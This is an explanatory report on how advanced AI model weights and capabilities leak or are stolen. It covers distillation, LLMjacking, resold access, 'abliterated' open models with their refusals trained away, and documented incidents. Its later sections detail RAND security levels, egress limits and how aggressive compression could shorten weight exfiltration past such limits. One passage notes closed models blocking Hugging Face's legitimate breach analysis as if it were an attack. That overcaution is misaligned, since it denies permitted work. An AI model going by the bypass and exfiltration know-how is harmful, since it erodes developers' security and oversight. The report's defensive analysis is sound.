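# Theft and illicit trade in advanced AI models: state espionage, copying and underground markets

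## What can leak from an AI company, and who wants it?

The illicit trade in AI models covers every way in which an advanced model, or a good part of what it can do, reaches people its developer never agreed to supply. These developers are mostly American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that sell the use of their best models over the internet and keep the models themselves on their own servers. Spies, competing AI companies, grey-market resellers and ordinary criminals try to get around that arrangement, and much of what they do involves no break-in.

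### Weights and what they cost

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of billions of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Each weight sets how strongly one small processing unit in the network affects another, and together they determine what text the model produces from a given input. Software sets the weights during training, without engineers choosing them. It feeds the model examples, measures how far off the output is and adjusts the weights slightly, over billions or trillions of examples.

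According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

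The end product of all this is a file. RAND put the weights of the leading models of 2024 in the terabytes, and a few terabytes fit on a portable hard drive. Getting access to the file may be very hard, but copying it costs almost nothing. Someone who steals the weights has the finished product, unlike someone who steals the blueprints of a jet engine and still has to build a factory. According to RAND, the holder then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning the layout the weights fit into. RAND estimated the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words (a token is a fragment of a word). The holder might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

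Companies can also lose know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Anyone who learns the techniques behind such gains can avoid some of the expense of finding them. The techniques are recorded in code, documents and chat messages, but researchers also remember them and can pass one on in conversation, which is impossible with a terabyte of weights. The recipient still has to train a model, however, whereas the routes described below provide one ready to use, or at least its answers.

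### Closed and open-weight models

A *closed* model is one whose weights stay with its developer. Customers use it through an app or an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and lets the developer bill for them. Some developers also let customers train a closed model further through the API.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*: some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source. The developer of an open-weight model may withhold the training code and data, or attach conditions to the licence, as Meta does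 with its Llama models.)

The difference matters most for *safeguards*, the measures developers use to stop harmful use of a model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. With a closed model, the developer controls all of these safeguards and can ban a user or fix a weakness for every customer at once. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, they can run it without the developer's monitoring or any filters on its servers. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training.

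People routinely alter open-weight models so that they stop refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, as these copies are called. Garraghan sells protection against this sort of thing, so "every" may be an exaggeration, but Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". A website can take a model down, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies that people have already made.

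Releasing weights openly can still be the right choice, because it lets people without hundreds of millions of dollars study and adapt capable models and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Safeguards also get in the way of honest users. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its servers, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

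### The four routes

The most direct route is to take the weights. An intruder or an employee copies the files out of the developer's systems without permission (security people call this *exfiltration*), and the recipient then has the same model the developer had that day. The copy keeps working indefinitely but doesn't get the developer's later updates.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends the stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without access to the stronger model's weights. If the developer notices, it can close the accounts, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected. It is unsettled whether distillation carries safeguards over to the new model or strips them out. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary,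 lists this among the questions that the American government's AI testing centre should study. Either way, the distiller decides what protections to add to its own model.

Other people want only to use a model. They run it on somebody else's account, API key or server at the owner's expense, which is known as *LLMjacking*, or they buy access from a *transfer station*, a grey-market proxy that resells closed models, often across regional bans. The buyer gets the real model with its full capabilities until someone cuts off access. Some of the safeguards still apply. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec caught looking for unprotected models. Its operators had wrapped their requests in a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, so they evidently expected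 commercial models to refuse. Account monitoring is much less effective against this kind of misuse, because the account that comes under suspicion belongs to the victim.

Finally, someone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and sell the result to criminals. This involves no theft from an AI company, but it belongs with the other trades because the customers also want a capable model that follows their instructions, and they settle for a weaker one. The gap in capability changes from month to month. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported an estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests.

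| Route | What the recipient holds | Can the developer withdraw it? | Do safeguards survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the weights | An exact copy, frozen at the date of the theft | No | Filters and monitoring do not; the holder can train away the refusals |
| Distillation | An imitation, inside a model that the recipient controls | No; the developer can only stop further questions | Unsettled; the distiller chooses what to add |
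| Stolen or resold access | A revocable account on the real model | Yes, once it identifies the account | Refusals and filters mostly do; monitoring often misses the real user |
| Altered open model | A weaker substitute, held outright | No | No; the seller has removed them |

Some hijackers steal access to open-weight models that a business runs on its own server. Shutting them out is then up to the business, and the model's developer may never learn of the hijacking.

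### Who wants what

State intelligence services have the strongest reason to steal the weights themselves. A government with its own copy of a model can remove its refusals and use it without a foreign company logging its questions or restricting what it asks. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked highest for importance. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle the threats from states. Several of them disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI companies, so they are not neutral about how much security is needed.

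An imitation of a model is enough for a rival company if it saves time and money. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and say the Chinese government was likely aware of it. These are allegations by one side in the technological contest between the United States and China.

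Resellers want to sell access for more than it costs them, to customers who can't or would rather not buy from the developer. Criminals want a tool that won't refuse them, that nobody can trace to them, and that someone else pays for. The operators Symantec observed avoided being traced and having to pay by using strangers' servers and keys.

Insiders may want money, serve one of the other parties, or have no motive and simply talk too much. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated recruiting employees and exploiting staff lapses as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. But these ratings are for know-how and apply only partly to weights, which are much easier to secure in one place.

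These parties also supply one another. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies buy access from resellers, through transfer stations, and use it to build rival models by distillation. The agencies also allege that Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If Garraghan is right that every open-weight model acquires an uncensored copy, some of the capability that Anthropic protected with safeguards could reach people using a model without safeguards. This is an inference from separate claims, and none of them establishes how much of Fable 5's capability would remain.

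The trade in access can also overlap with the trade in weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that the American start-up Fireworks AI found in the autumn of 2026 that intruders had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers. The report links the intrusion to LLMjacking, a crime that usually targets computing time.

### Theft, leak, breach of terms

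People describe all these things as "stolen", but more precise terms are useful. In April 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill against distillation called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, although distillation doesn't involve taking a model.

*Theft* is taking weights, a password or a key without the owner's permission. An employee who copies the weights for a foreign service commits theft, even if they were allowed to work on the model. In a *leak*, someone who received a copy from the developer passes it on or publishes it. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. A *breach of terms* is a customer doing what the contract forbids. OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic has similar restrictions, according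 to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. The company may be entitled to sue over a breach, but a breach isn't automatically a crime. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that the company would have to prove who acted and through which account.

Much distillation is lawful. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper small ones. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and said that AI companies generally do it to each other, which makes the practice common, though not necessarily permitted. Even the advisory's list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Anyone can download that model and query it on their own hardware, so Moonshot needed no false account to do so.

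Mass distillation through disguised accounts is the hard case. Sokhansanj argues that it is not theft under current American law. Distillation copies no code, so copyright doesn't cover it. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also finds copyright infringement unlikely. Trade-secret law protects what a company takes reasonable care to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The distiller's legal risk comes from how they gain access. Someone who returns under a false name or through a proxy after a provider has cut them off may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, likewise argues that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller reached the model and what limits governed that access.

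Beck Reed Riden, a law firm with a trade-secret practice, sets out the contrary theory that the secret is everything the model has learned. On this view, the owner chose to expose that knowledge only through controlled access, and mass extraction takes what the owner held back. But when the New York Times asked Sarah Tishler, a partner at the firm, whether such extraction is illegal, she said that was not clear, in a passage that the firm's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reproduces. The newspaper added that courts had not explicitly decided the trade-secret question.

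Sokhansanj seems to be right about answers that any paying customer could see, because it is hard to keep something secret while selling it. The argument is weaker for material that developers hide, such as the full *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. Sokhansanj grants that obtaining this text would change the case, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of anyone doing so. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI listed "chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning extraction" among the distillers' tactics. If they mean the hidden text, the trade-secret theory is considerably stronger.

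Almost anyone would call it unauthorised access when a reseller logs in with a stolen key, but a reseller who shares out a subscription they paid for may only be breaching the terms of service. A customer who buys cheap resold access may have no way to tell which kind they are getting.

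## Have the weights of a leading model ever been stolen?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading closed model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. In December 2026 the Financial Times examined how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays the findings. A former National Security Council official called both companies' defences too weak to stop a state like China, but the article reports no theft.

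That answer rests on narrow definitions. A theft that nobody noticed, or that a company kept to itself, doesn't count as confirmed. A leak doesn't count as a theft, although the weights end up in strangers' hands just the same. These are the main incidents on the public record:

| When | What happened | What got out | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google engineer Linwei Ding copied files | Designs and software for AI data centres | Conviction for theft, under appeal |
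| Early 2023 | A hacker entered OpenAI's internal forum | Staff discussions of the technology | Press report, citing insiders |
| March 2023 | Someone posted Meta's LLaMA online | Complete weights | Leak; thousands of people have copies |
| January 2024 | Someone posted "miqu", a Mistral model | Compressed weights of an older model | Leak; Mistral's chief executive confirmed it |
| July 2025 | xAI engineer Xuechen Li allegedly copied files | Confidential files | Allegation in a civil suit |
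| April 2026 | Outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview | Use of the model | Press report; Anthropic said it was investigating |
| October 2026 | Intruders broke into Fireworks AI twice | Customer data and, reportedly, unfinished models | Fireworks confirms the break-ins; the models rest on press reports |

### The LLaMA and miqu leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy for noncommercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people copied them faster than Meta could have them taken down. Within days a programmer had one of the smaller versions running on a laptop. Meta never publicly named the source of the leak. In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for free.

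The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral sold only through its API. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The model was an old one that Mistral had built on Llama 2, and the leaked copy was *quantised*, meaning shrunk by storing each weight less precisely. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but didn't demand the model's removal.

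These are probably the one or two leaks that RAND had in mind in 2024. In both cases the developer had given the files to outsiders, so nobody had to break through its security. The leaks are therefore poor evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic could keep an intruder out, but better evidence of what happens after a leak. Meta had lawyers and the cooperation of the big hosting sites, and still couldn't get LLaMA back.

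### Engineers who took documents

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved the technology used to train models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The Cipher Brief, which covered the case before the verdict, reports that the files included specifications for Google's own AI chips, details of its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Published counts of the files range from more than 500 to more than 1,000.

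According to the original indictment, Ding pasted the contents of Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. This method works for design documents but not for terabytes of model weights.

While he was still at Google, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. He did not tell Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes a document he circulated at Zhisuan claiming experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and proposing to replicate and upgrade it. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern scan his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

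Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, about nineteen months after Ding began making them. He said he had saved the files as evidence of his work. He resigned about a week later, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, the more serious charge (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Both charges required prosecutors to show that Ding took the secrets, but for espionage they also had to show that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria found that no reasonable jury could have concluded this from the evidence (The Next Web,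 *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

The timing of the evidence may have mattered, because Chhabria's ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. His application to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, which looks like the strongest sign that he had the Chinese state in mind, came in late 2023.

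In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Atkins (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing later that year, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property". These can both be true, because the first remark bears on whether Ding was colluding with a government and the second on what he did to his employer. Chhabria sentenced him to just under a year in prison. Each theft count carried up to ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, while Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, which does not require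 a jury verdict.

Since August, the Ding case has supported only the claim that an engineer with ordinary access stole valuable know-how from Google to help start-ups in China, including his own, and that Google took more than a year and a half to notice. People often cite the case as proof that the Chinese state steals American AI, but it no longer supports that claim.

The other prominent case involves no foreign buyer. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to his own devices in July, shortly after selling about $7 million of company stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li admitted taking files and had tried to hide what he did. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI has an interest in the matter, since Musk was already fighting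 OpenAI in court. It also didn't publicly claim that Li had taken Grok's weights. But the suit shows that a company's secrets may be worth most to a nearby competitor.

### Break-ins that reached something else

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and stole details of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach in April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and no customer data had been stolen. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

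Bengio and colleagues cite another breach at a leading AI company, an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. *AI #192*, a weekly commentary by thezvi, reports that in the autumn of 2026 red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat service, through flaws in third parties' software. This claim comes from one commentator, and the red teamers meant no harm. But if it is right, a hostile group could have got in the same way and read the kind of technical discussion that the hacker found at OpenAI.

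In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor's systems. On that account, the group could use the model but did not have its weights, and Anthropic could cut off their access.

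The incident that came closest to a theft of weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and its investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group that was after money. The group took account and billing information along with "secrets", the digital keys that programs use to log in to one another. In the second, an intruder attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, got from there to the company's development machines on 24 October, and ran its own program on them. The intruder reached datasets and "other AI-related data".

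That last phrase could mean many things. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Ukrainian agency UNN, states more specifically that in some cases the attackers gained access to "partially created" AI models. UNN attributes this to the first break-in, whereas Greig lists the AI-related data under the second. The Taiwanese report mentioned earlier explicitly refers to incomplete model weights.

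If these reports are right, intruders reached model weights in 2026, but that falls well short of stealing a leading model. The models were unfinished and belonged to Fireworks' customers, and none of the reports names one. Businesses that use a service like this often train an open-weight model further on their own data, so much of what the intruders found may already have been public. Losing the private data may have hurt the customers more than losing the weights.

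### Hacking attributed to China

eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports a figure that seems to bear directly on the question. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, found that China-linked hackers accounted for more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies.

The figure is a share, not a count of intrusions. It leaves out criminals, who did most of the damage at Fireworks. "Technology companies" covers far more than AI developers, and eWeek's account of CrowdStrike's published findings names no AI company as a victim. Not all the hackers were after technology. According to CrowdStrike, one of their aims was to get from a technology company into its customers' systems, and an ordinary software supplier is as good a target for that as an AI developer. CrowdStrike does say that AI capabilities are likely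 to be high-value targets, but that is its interpretation of the hackers' motives.

CrowdStrike also sells protection against these hackers and, like any security firm, can count only the intrusions it detects and can attribute. The figure could still be right, and it supports the view that Chinese state hackers are very active against the technology industry. But it provides almost no evidence about whether they have gone after model weights.

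In a smaller case, Proofpoint, another security vendor, described a group it calls TA419, which posed as American AI insiders in emails to people who work on AI policy (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July they pretended to be Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, formerly of the State Department. They invited experts to join a panel that didn't exist or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Once a target was in conversation with them, they sent files carrying malware or tried to get a password.

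Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, because other governments also want to know what Washington is planning for AI. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, and Stan's account includes no confirmed break-in to anyone's email. Proofpoint concluded that they were interested in how the United States makes policy rather than in stealing technology. Policy plans are worth spying on because somebody who knows which export controls are coming can buy chips before they take effect, but such spying has little to do with stealing a model.

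China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking, but a government would presumably deny hacking whether or not it was doing any, so the denials are little evidence either way. Most of the recent accusations about AI concern distillation. China rejects these too, but it also defends the technique as common practice in the industry, which is a claim others can check.

### Coxon's claim about spies

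In October 2026, Jacob Coxon told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked how certain he was, he said "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Coxon had worked for three years on *pretraining*, the main stage of training a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

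Coxon has inside knowledge of both companies, so he would have a good idea of how closely they watch their researchers. NDTV reports his complaint that AI companies vet their staff far less strictly than defence contractors do. But a pretraining researcher wouldn't ordinarily see counter-intelligence files. Neither NDTV nor the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relays the South China Morning Post's coverage, mentions any suspect, incident or document he offered as evidence. The number is his own estimate, and he hasn't published how he arrived at it.

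Coxon also needed the claim to answer the usual objection to slowing AI down, which is that China would catch up. He replied that a lead over China is worth little if China can steal the results whenever it likes. This doesn't make him insincere, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible. Saying that spies are almost certainly present, without narrowing down who they might be, casts suspicion on all the leading AI researchers from China who work in the United States. Antena 3 cites the think tank MacroPolo's finding that they made up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the country, slightly more than Americans did. Antena 3 also states that nearly 40 per cent of the staff at American AI laboratories are Chinese, but it seems to have taken this from the same figure,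 which covers top specialists across the country, not laboratory employees. Triolo's reported objection is that the accusation was made without evidence, and he offered no evidence that it is false.

There are general reasons to take the possibility of theft seriously. According to The Cipher Brief, Christopher Wray said when he was FBI director that the bureau had about 2,000 open investigations into Chinese espionage, though these covered every kind of target. Expert ratings gathered by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues indicate that recruiting insiders is feasible even for modest attackers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most attractive targets. It would be surprising if Chinese intelligence had never tried to recruit someone at either company, but there is no public evidence on whether it has succeeded. In the one case that went to a jury, the government alleged that an engineer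 had stolen AI secrets for China's benefit, and the judge found that it hadn't proved the part about benefiting China.

"Probably" may be a fair guess about spies at these companies, but "90%" makes that guess sound like a measurement. The second half of Coxon's claim, that China could take the companies' advances at any time, needs separate support even if the first half is true. A spy on the staff who could pass on know-how could not necessarily deliver the weights. That would require permission to read them and a way to get the files out before anyone noticed.

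## What would it take for a state to steal the weights, and what stands in its way?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, is the usual reference on this question. Its five security levels have become the common scale for rating AI companies.

The team interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the paper's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies and six were government security specialists. The rest came from the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. The team also read research papers and accounts of past break-ins, and listed ways to get at a model's weights. It included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

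The experts then scored how feasible each method was for different kinds of attacker, and RAND roughly averaged the scores. The scores are informed opinion. They also assume a target with the basic defences of an average technology company, so they are a better guide to which attackers can use a method at all than to their chances of success against OpenAI.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND identified 38 methods of attack, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking: exploiting software flaws, stealing or guessing passwords, attacking the system that checks who may log in, or finding a way around that system, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Others go through a supplier whose equipment or code the company uses. An attacker can also enter the building, tap a cable, or pick up the faint electrical signals that computers give off. An intelligence service can bribe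 or blackmail staff, or plant an agent among them. The last group is specific to AI and includes distillation.

Real operations combine several of these. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which had gone unpatched for more than two years after a fix was available. This is why RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights if an engineer in debt is paid to steal them.

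The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders. They disagreed much more about what the most capable states can do, especially about reading signals from hardware and about stockpiles of *zero-days*, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. This disagreement is hard to settle because the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

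### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five *operational capacities*, OC1 to OC5, according to what they can put into a single operation. Each has a matching *security level*, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

| Attacker | Typical example | People and time | Budget | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
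| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

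Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they are in the OC3 row because they already have access that a syndicate would have to gain.

The budgets understate a state's resources because they cover one operation and leave out what the agency already has, such as hacking tools it has used before, taps on communication networks and agents it recruited years ago. RAND also points out that a flaw in a web browser might cost half a million dollars to find or buy, but the agency can use it against many targets.

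The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred standard (OC4) operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority (OC5) ones. The protection a company needs therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants its model, which the company can't observe. RAND's definitions of the security levels also become more hedged towards the top. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, whereas for SL5 RAND claims only that a company could plausibly say it would stop most OC5 ones.

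### From SL3 to SL5

At SL3 a company has to assume an attacker may already be inside. It keeps the weights in a few central places and reduces the number of people who can access them. Those people work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also uses two independent layers of security, so that one mistake doesn't expose the weights.

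At SL4, a company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave, and specialised hardware handles every outside connection. The company keeps personal devices away from the weights, periodically tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. The number of independent security layers rises to four. RAND expected this level to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it.

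At SL5, the company keeps weights that aren't being used to serve customers on a network with no outside connection, behind eight layers of security. Everyone who goes near them has an escort. The company accepts software and hardware only from its own staff or an extremely reliable source. If something breaks, engineers may have to leave it broken, because plugging in an outside device to diagnose the fault could let an attacker in.

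This conflicts with how AI companies earn their money, because a model that answers millions of customers has to run on machines connected to them. According to *CloakLM* (2026), serving a model is also harder to protect than training it, because training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters, whereas serving spreads copies over rented chips and shared data centres in many places. RAND didn't think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

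Part of the remedy would be new hardware. Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in sealed devices that can use a key without revealing it, and RAND recommended developing something similar for model weights. Companies would also have to rebuild their data centres. Such work takes years, and some other measures are hard for a private company to carry out. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence, but a company cannot investigate an applicant's foreign contacts as a government can. RAND therefore expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5.

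Some of its experts did not accept the scale. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 measures would be enough against anybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Getting two terabytes out of the building

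A thief who reaches the weights still has to move them, and their size is one of the few things that help the defender. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would be a two-terabyte file. If the developer quantises the model to four bits (half a byte) per weight, the file shrinks to half a terabyte.

| Size of file | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
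| 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23 days |
| 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | Just under 6 days |

At a gigabit a second, the speed of a good office connection, a thief could copy the weights overnight. A server limited to one megabyte a second would send data 125 times more slowly, but that is still ample for legitimate use. A page of English text takes up about three kilobytes, so the server could send more than 300 pages every second.

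This is the idea behind an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. The company works out how much data its customers need and makes it physically impossible to send much more. An intruder with complete control of the server could still need weeks to copy out the weights.

A limit on outgoing data works less well for a whole service than for one server. If 100 million people each receive ten pages a day, the answers come to three terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the model. A cap that allows this much traffic wouldn't stop a thief who could send out weights in place of answers. The company therefore also has to check that outgoing data looks like answers, and to cap each group of machines separately. Weights can also leave by other routes, such as backups, transfers between data centres and a hard drive in somebody's bag, and each route needs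 its own control.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. The disruption may depend largely on the type of work. A chatbot that sends out only text can operate under a tight cap, but a service that generates video can't, and neither can researchers who train one model across several sites.

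An egress limit also just slows a theft, which helps only if someone is watching for it. Google took about nineteen months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads.

### Does compression defeat the limit?

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues argued that thieves could shrink the file much further than developers do. Developers need a compressed model to run quickly, which in practice limits them to about fourfold compression. A thief can accept a file that is unusable when it arrives and repair it with some further training. Brown and colleagues claimed compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss, and concluded that this could cut the transfer time from months to days.

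The calculation assumes that an intruder has already broken in, controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights. The company inspects its outgoing traffic and limits it to what customers need, so the intruder can use only a tiny share of it. The number of days the theft takes, *T*, is the size of the compressed file divided by the amount the intruder can get out each day. If the company has a fixed chance *p* of noticing on any one day, the theft's chance of success is (1 − *p*)^*T*.

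The example is a model of 1.8 trillion weights, roughly what people believe GPT-4 to have had, compressed 32 times. At the top of the study's range, the intruder can use one part in 5,000 of the outgoing traffic. The formula then gives these times:

| What the average customer receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same and one image | 4 months | Under 4 days |
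| The same and half an hour of speech | 6 days | Under 5 hours |
| The same and half an hour of video | Under 4 hours | 7 minutes |

"Months to days" applies to the second row. In a text-only service, stealing even the compressed weights takes half a year. Adding one image per customer per day speeds up the theft more than compression does, because it multiplies the traffic the company has to let through by about fifty.

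The odds of success depend heavily on how alert the company is. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection per day, so an intruder typically goes unnoticed for years and the six-month theft succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. If the daily chance of detection were 1 per cent, the theft would succeed about 15 per cent of the time.

The compression results are also weaker than the headline claim. Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The smaller model's score fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 at roughly fourteenfold compression, which they round up to sixteen. The larger model's score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 at sevenfold compression, and to 48.5 at between ten- and elevenfold. The larger model had received only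 a twentieth as much repair training, so a thief who trained it for longer might do better. The claim of compression by 100 times or more rests on a model with 70 billion weights, for which they compared the compressed weights with the originals but didn't run full tests of the repaired model.

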